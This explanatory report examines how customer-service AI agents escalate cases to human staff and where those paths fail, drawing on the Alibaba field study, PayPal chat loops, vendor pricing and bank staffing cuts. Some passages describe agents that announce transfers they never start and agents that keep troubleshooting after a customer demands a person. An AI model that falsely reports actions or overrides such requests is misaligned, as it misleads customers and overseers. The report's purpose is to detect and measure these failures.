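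In some cases, any way of waiting does harm. Suppose a small firm sends its payroll at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon, and the bank's software stops it because one of the 15 bank accounts is new. If the bank holds the whole payroll, 15 people go without wages over the weekend. It would do less harm to pay the 14 accounts that the firm paid last month and hold only the payment to the new one. Similarly, a traveller might arrive at midnight to find that her hotel has no room. Keeping her complaint open until morning protects her claim but doesn't give her a bed. The booking company's agent could pay up to, say, €150 for another room and let a person decide later who bears the cost.

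Every default also needs a time limit. A bank can hold a transfer for two hours as a precaution, but if it holds the transfer for two weeks, it has in practice refused it. When the limit passes, the system should alert a second person who is on duty instead of emailing the same unread inbox again.

### Nights, call-backs and languages

Small night teams are inefficient. With three handovers an hour at 12 minutes each, one employee is busy only 60 percent of the time, yet the formula gives a 36 percent chance that a customer waits more than 15 minutes. A second employee cuts the chance to about 2 percent, but few companies will pay for one. A bank can keep one person on duty for cases where waiting does harm, such as held transfers and customers with no working card, and offer everyone else an appointment.

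Call-backs move work to a quieter hour but don't reduce it. If 70 customers an hour ask for a person between nine and eleven, and 13 staff can handle 65 an hour, about ten afternoon appointments will absorb the excess, provided the afternoon is quieter. An officer should accept the case and read the record before she calls. The customer also needs a way to tell the officer from a fraudster, so the bank could show her name and a one-time code in its app and have her read out the code. If the customer misses the call, the case should stay open and the officer should try again.

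Customers wait longer when language differences split a team into smaller ones. Suppose 50 of the 60 hourly handovers are in English and ten are in Spanish, and 11 of the 14 employees handle the English cases while three handle the Spanish ones. About 20 percent of English-speaking customers and 13 percent of Spanish-speaking customers would wait more than 15 minutes, compared with 4 percent if all the employees spoke both languages. The company can avoid some of these delays by hiring bilingual staff who take English cases when no Spanish-speaking customer is waiting.

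A customer who chats with an agent in fluent Spanish may expect the person who takes over to speak it too. If nobody who speaks her language is available, the agent should tell her before the handover and offer an interpreter or an appointment. If the chat is machine-translated, the officer needs to see the original text beside the translation. For example, "Me hicieron confirmar el pago" means "they made me confirm the payment". A translation that reads "I confirmed the payment" leaves out that someone made her do it, which may entitle her to a refund.

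### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

In June 2026, Brightbeam AI published *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a design that covers much of this sequence. It defines standard messages for work that people and AI agents share. A program called the coordinator checks each message against the company's rules and adds it to a log that keeps every earlier entry.

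An agent that should not decide a case sends an *abstention* with a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The cardholder's claim would fall under the limit on authority. Staff reading the log can then tell whether an agent stopped on purpose or crashed. If a bank saw many abstentions for conflicting policies, it would know to fix the policies.

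When an agent needs only one fact or judgement, it can send a *whisper*, a question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an HR agent asks whether parents who adopt get the same leave as biological parents. The options are "yes", "no" and "case by case", and the agent uses "case by case" if nobody answers by 5 p.m. That default is sensible, but the company could choose "no" instead, and the agent would then refuse the leave if nobody answered. A whisper should therefore never have a reserved decision as its default. The agent in the example also reuses the answer for later employees, so somebody who took 30 seconds to reply may have set company policy.

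A whisper leaves the case with the agent. To transfer the case, a participant proposes a handover with a note, and the coordinator reassigns it only after the receiver accepts. In one example, a support desk changes shifts at 3 a.m., and the outgoing leader hands over three tickets with a warning that the agent's draft for one quotes an old shipping policy. However, the sample code checks for acceptance from the incoming shift as a whole. A bank should require acceptance from a named officer, or it will have a record of acceptance when no individual has taken the case.

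Shahid and colleagues advise companies to keep sensitive text in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the log, but they acknowledge that confidentiality and the right to erasure need more work. They also say the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

The project's two versions of the program, written in different programming languages, pass the same technical checks, which shows that they handle messages as the design specifies. The tests have not yet measured whether customers get an answer sooner or officers make better decisions, and Shahid and colleagues list pilots and comparative studies as future work. A company whose ticket system already records who accepted each case has little reason to replace it yet, though it could add the abstention categories with little effort.

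## How do escalation paths fail?

Some customers never reach a person. Others reach one who arrives too late, approves whatever the AI agent has prepared, or can't change the result.

### What happened when workers took over at Alibaba

The best field evidence on takeovers comes from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. From 15 August, 302 of them supervised an AI agent in standardised chats, took over when necessary, and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. Wang and colleagues analysed the 680,676 chats that these workers handled or supervised.

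Across all chats, service became about 3 percent faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contact. A manager who saw only those averages would have missed the drop in ratings for standardised chats, which made up 5.8 percent of the total. With the agent, these chats were about 15 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

The researchers sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by type of escalation to find out where the ratings fell. They paired each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled alone. The table shows the differences, with the study's logarithmic figures for duration converted to percentages.

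| Type of escalation | Agent's chats | Duration | Customers who returned within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 (44%) | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional: software detected frustration or doubt | 954 (9%) | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Human-initiated: the worker stepped in first | 1,362 (12%) | 10% longer | Down 3 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
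| None | 3,874 (35%) | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

Workers repaired technical failures well, though it took them longer than handling the whole chat themselves. In an example from the study, a customer paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The agent said there was no issue with the refund. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

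Alibaba gave the agent only standardised chats, but it still needed a person in 65 percent of them. The chats it finished alone are just as worrying, because customers rated them much lower than chats with a worker, although they returned no more often. Weighted by the number of chats, this group accounts for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's style, since it seems to have resolved their problems about as often as workers did. A company that measured only containment would have counted all 3,874 of these chats as successes.

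### Why late takeovers went badly

Emotional escalations tended to happen late in the chat, after several fruitless exchanges. Technical and human-initiated escalations came earlier, while most customers were only mildly annoyed.

Workers also made less effort after an emotional escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other types, and took the initiative in 44 percent of chats, compared with about 57 percent. They asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, although they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues connect this with *learned helplessness*, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help.

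That explanation is plausible, but one message fewer is a small difference. Workers also wrote a smaller share of the conversation, 43 percent compared with 65 percent after technical escalations, but this partly reflects how long the agent had been talking before they joined. A worker who has to read a long, angry exchange while handling two other chats may simply have less time to help.

Pay could have contributed too. Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus for the chats they handled from start to finish, but paid them by volume for standardised chats. A worker therefore gained little by spending ten extra minutes winning back an angry customer. The same pay applied to technical escalations, so pay alone can't explain the difference, but a company that wants employees to rescue difficult cases should pay them for the time.

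Full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but they would spend the whole day with angry customers and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. Alibaba would also have lost a benefit of the mixed role. Workers who supervised the agent switched away from their other chats less often, and the ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. It may be cheaper to keep the mixed role and make the software escalate sooner. A company can check this by counting the messages before each takeover and comparing how often customers contact it again after each type of escalation.

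### How far the Alibaba results apply

Random assignment makes the overall fall of 0.41 points fairly trustworthy, but the comparison between types is weaker. The researchers matched chats on the topic, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and several facts about the customer and the worker. But the emotional group contains only customers who later became frustrated, while their matches include many who stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers might have rated any conversation badly. The group without escalations has the opposite problem, because it contains the chats that went smoothly, which makes the agent look faster than it is.

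Few customers leave a rating, so the figure for emotional escalations is based on only 446 rated chats, including those in the comparison group. A company could test the effect of timing by making its frustration trigger more sensitive in a random half of its chats and comparing repeat contact with the other half.

The system also dates from 2024, and the workers were freelancers who followed written procedures. Newer agents probably need human help with fewer standardised chats. But companies can now give them harder cases. If a person takes over too late, the delay does more damage when a customer is trying to recover her savings than when she is asking about a coupon.

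### Offers of a person that lead nowhere

Every customer in the Alibaba experiment had a worker assigned to the chat, but many customers elsewhere have to get past the software first. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes what happened after hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account. PayPal's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her with a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times, and nobody joined the chat.

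Pollick spent two weeks trying to recover $125, and PayPal's executive office didn't answer her letter. The company apologised and returned the money only after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted it. His column tells her side of the story and doesn't explain why the transfer failed. PayPal's assistant had evidently detected that she needed a person, so a better escalation trigger would not have helped her.

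Surveys suggest that such loops are common, although they don't show how often they happen. De Ondernemer's *90 procent van de consumenten ergert zich aan chatbots* reports a survey by the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond in which almost 90 percent of respondents said they often got stuck in a loop without access to an employee. People who have had trouble with chatbots may be more likely to answer such a survey. In the same article, Niek Hogenboom, whose company builds customer service agents, says that businesses decide how many steps a customer must complete before a transfer, and that some chatbots are meant to keep customers away from employees.

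The simplest way to find a loop is to have employees or contractors pose as customers and ask for a person on each channel, at different hours and in different words. These test customers should record how long it takes to reach somebody and when an ordinary customer would have given up. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, a company that sells AI agents, in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes. If 60 test customers all get through, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent, so a large company should repeat the test every week.

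Logs can also reveal loops. PYMNTS reports that New York City's proposed rule would require a record of whether the system offered a transfer, whether the customer accepted it, and what happened next. Such a record of Pollick's chat would have shown four offers, four acceptances and no transfer.

### Requests that the system misses or resists

When a customer asks for a person and doesn't get one, the company should check whether the agent understood the request. In the telephone-support chat from *XYEval*, the agent's recorded reasoning shows that it understood the demand for a transfer but put troubleshooting first, so training it to recognize more ways of asking wouldn't fix this.

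Some agents miss a request for a person. A customer might write "is anybody actually there?" or "can someone ring me?" without using the word "person". A company can collect 200 such messages from old chats and count how many its system records as requests, and how many of those lead straight to a transfer. The first count shows how often the agent recognises requests, and the second shows how often it then acts on them immediately.

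### Transfers that exist only in words

An agent can write "I'm connecting you with a colleague" without starting a transfer. The customer then waits for someone who doesn't know about her. *MemComposer* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, calls this a fake transfer in its grading rules. To pass, the agent must use the transfer tool as well as tell the customer. The grading rules also include a warning about tasks where the agent should change nothing in the company's records. An agent can appear to succeed at these by doing nothing, even if it has lied about a transfer.

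Other tests would miss some false transfers. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs its automated judge to treat an announced transfer as a false claim only if the agent has a transfer tool. That is reasonable in a simulation without employees, but a company that copied the rule could approve an agent that promises transfers it can't make. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the simulated caller hangs up once the agent says the transfer is happening, so the test can't show whether anybody would have answered. Mazza and Levi's checker accepts a statement that a person will get in touch, which proves only that the agent made the promise.

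A company therefore has to compare the agent's words with its other records. For each announced transfer, it should look for a tool call, an entry in a queue and the name of the employee who accepted the case. It should also match each promised call-back with an outgoing call.

### Empty queues and lost information

Even when the agent does transfer the customer, there may be nobody to answer. One of Elliott's readers spends five to ten minutes answering prompts to reach a person, and nine times out of ten gets voicemail. A company should count the handovers that no employee accepted by the promised time and break them down by hour and language, because the average can look good even if nobody staffs the Spanish-language queue on Sundays.

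The queue can also fill up when the agent stops working. ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on 3 September 2026, with Claude down for nearly three hours. The article promotes a supplier of telephone services, which has an interest in making AI look unreliable, but any company whose agent depends on an outside model should plan for an outage.

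Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests an hour, of which its agent normally completes 900, and its staff can handle 110 an hour. If the agent fails for two hours and every request goes to the staff, 1,780 will still be waiting when it is restored. Even if the agent then handles nine in ten of those, the staff will need almost 18 hours to clear the other 178, because they have spare capacity for only 10 extra requests an hour. The company can rehearse such a failure by switching the agent off for half an hour on a quiet morning and checking whether customers get a telephone number or an appointment, and whether urgent cases go first.

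Information can get lost even when the transfer works. Another of Elliott's readers complains that employees ask for his name, address and membership number even though he has already confirmed them that day. Some repeated checks protect customers, such as those before a change of bank details. A company can measure the rest by sampling conversations after a handover and counting how often the employee asks for something the customer has already given. It can also ask employees to state what the customer wants before replying, and compare their answers with the customer's first message.

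### Employees who approve whatever they see

An employee who receives the case in time may still approve the agent's recommendation without examining it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

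The study was small, and classifying an X-ray differs from deciding a refund. Still, it shows that competence alone offers little protection. The radiologists were trained to read the images, had them on the screen and were free to disagree.

People may defer to advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. So a bank would probably gain little by labelling the recommendation "AI-generated". Hiding the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own view seems more promising, because she can't defer to it while forming that view.

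Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they let officials defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and let the people who bought or built it avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He would also let the public examine that justification before the system goes into use.

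People do sometimes catch mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them. An officer who sees only an agent's summary has no comparable information to check it against.

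Crootof and colleagues describe different roles a person can play, which suggests another reply. A reviewer who corrects few errors may still give the customer a hearing or take responsibility for the result. That is true, but companies usually justify reviewers as a protection against errors, and when they do, Green's demand for evidence is fair. Green does not argue that software should decide alone. Where the law reserves a decision for a person, the company has to involve one anyway, so it should find out under what conditions its reviewers notice mistakes.

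A bank can start by measuring the *overturn rate*, the share of recommendations that officers reverse. As with Garfield's lawyers, a low rate is ambiguous until someone tests the officers with planted errors. Suppose officers overturn 2 percent of real recommendations and catch 20 of 50 planted errors (40 percent). If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, and the officers' reversals are correct, the agent is wrong in about 5 percent of cases (2 ÷ 0.4). In every 100 cases, officers stop two errors and three reach customers. The bank must remove the planted cases before they affect anyone.

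### Employees who can't change the result

A customer can also reach an attentive employee who isn't allowed to help. One of Elliott's readers couldn't correct the date of a doctor's appointment because the staff member kept repeating the same scripted phrase. The reader accepted the wrong date and said a bot would have served her about as well. The company probably recorded that she reached a person quickly and that her request was resolved.

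The company should therefore measure the time until the customer reaches somebody with authority to decide, not just the time until an employee answers. If the first employee answers in three minutes but the customer waits until Thursday for someone who can approve the refund, the company should report the wait until Thursday. It should also count the refusals it reverses after a journalist, a regulator or a senior manager gets involved, which is how Pollick got her money back. If most of these customers turn out to be right, the employees who handle ordinary complaints need more authority.

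Some employees are blamed for results they don't control. A supervisor may be watching three chats when she takes over a fourth in which the AI agent has already misled the customer, and then receive the bad rating herself. Alibaba largely avoided this by excluding standardised chats from its quality bonus, but that also weakened the reward for rescuing them. It would be fairer to judge the employee on what happened after she took over and the AI agent's manager on what happened before. A company can check whether it is blaming the wrong people by reviewing upheld complaints and counting how often the employee it held responsible had too little time, information or authority to prevent the mistake.

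Giving employees authority carries its own risks, because impostors also target human support staff. They may prefer an employee to software, since an employee can feel sympathy and make exceptions. PYMNTS reports that the California Chamber of Commerce cited the security of account changes by telephone in objecting to the state's 15-minute rule. This concern is a good reason for strict identity checks, but not for denying customers a person. The employee should be free to decide the case but not to skip the checks, however urgent the caller sounds. The company can have authorised testers call without the right credentials and count how often staff let them through. A target for short calls is likely to increase that rate.

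### Prices that reward containment

Many of these failures continue because somebody benefits from them, or at least isn't harmed by them. Some suppliers of AI agents charge for each conversation their agent finishes. Fin, sold by the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome". An outcome can be a confirmed resolution, where the customer says the answer helped, or an assumed one, where the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, a frustrated customer who "just leaves" counts as an assumed resolution, and the business using Fin pays the $0.99.

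If the same customer asks for a person, Fin charges nothing, so the supplier earns more from a customer who gives up quietly than from one who insists. Several details soften this incentive. Fin advises companies to set up rules for handing over when it detects frustration, and it doesn't charge for those handovers. Since changing its pricing in March (Fin, 2026), it has also charged for handovers that a company has built into a procedure. And it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but a customer who telephones instead may still be counted as resolved.

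The company that uses the agent may have a stronger incentive than the supplier to keep cases with the agent. If a contact with an employee costs $7.80, the average in Deloitte's survey, the company saves $6.81 whenever Fin keeps the case for $0.99. These incentives don't prove that anyone makes employees hard to reach on purpose, but a manager whose bonus depends on containment has little reason to check whether the transfer button works.

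Zendesk, another supplier of customer service software, introduced new categories for conversations on 18 May 2026. PYMNTS contradicts itself about them, reporting both that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes and that it charges for them "accordingly". According to Zendesk's help pages, these conversations are called assisted escalations and don't count against the customer's paid allowance. This changed little, because an earlier page, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, already excluded a conversation from the charge as soon as it went to a person.

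More importantly, Zendesk has changed the success rate that companies see. When a customer hasn't replied for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request. If the conversation passes this check, Zendesk counts a *verified resolution*, which the company pays for. If it fails, Zendesk counts a *contained resolution*, which is free. The automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions but now includes both, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026).

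Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations in a month. In 100 of them the agent only exchanges small talk, 300 go to employees, 200 are contained and 400 are verified. The new formula counts contained conversations as well as verified ones, so the shop's automated resolution rate rises from 40 to 60 percent although its customers get the same service. Zendesk warned its customers that the rate might rise, and it reports contained and verified conversations separately, so a manager can still find the 40 percent figure. A manager who gives the board only the higher figure will overstate what the agent achieves.

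Even a verified resolution depends on a model's reading of the text. If an agent politely tells a customer that she has no right to a refund and she believes it, the conversation may look satisfactory. A company should telephone a random sample of customers from both groups to ask whether their problem is solved, and track repeat contact on every channel for at least a week. At Alibaba, 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and a 24-hour or 72-hour window would have missed some of those contacts.

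### Staff cut before the agent had proved itself

A misleading success rate does the most damage when a company uses it to decide how many people to employ. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank said the technology had been reducing calls to its staff. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that employees said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

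The union took the dispute to Australia's Fair Work Commission. In August, the bank reversed the decision and confirmed to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that it had been wrong to conclude the 45 jobs were no longer needed. The employees could stay or take a payment to leave.

The bank may still be able to manage with fewer people. By May 2026, its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that an outside contractor had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's chats. But the chatbot's figure is close to a containment rate and has the same weakness. The union's figures for 2026 are also a poor guide to what AI replaced. The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that, of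 about 120 roles the bank cut in April, the union counted only six as affected by automation.

The Swedish payments company Klarna changed course more gradually. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

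Both companies could have tested the staffing effect before relying on it. For three months, a bank can send a random fifth of its callers straight to employees and let the AI agent answer the rest first, then compare the total employee time per customer, including repeat calls and complaints. If the agent saves four minutes on the first call but causes a six-minute second call for half of its customers, the average saving is one minute per customer. The bank should wait for this result before it cuts staff, because it can't quickly train replacements for experienced disputes officers.

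### Following a request to its end

Each stage of an escalation path can look acceptable when measured separately, even if most customers don't get what they need. A company can see the combined effect by following one group of requests through every stage. The figures here are invented.

| Stage | Customers remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a person | 1,000 | – |
| System recorded the request | 960 | 40 |
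| Agent started a transfer | 930 | 30 |
| An employee accepted the case | 850 | 80 |
| The case reached somebody who could decide it | 640 | 210 |
| That person decided by the promised time | 560 | 80 |
| Customer did not return with the same problem within seven days | 470 | 90 |

This bank could truthfully report that 85 percent of customers who ask for a person reach one, even though fewer than half get a timely decision that lasts. The largest loss occurs between the employee who answers and someone with authority to decide, so hiring more people to answer the phones would help very little. The bank would do better to raise the amount these employees can approve or send disputes directly to the officers who decide them.

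The bank has to estimate the first row from a random sample of chats, as it does for other missed escalations. Somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the containment rate should read the sample.
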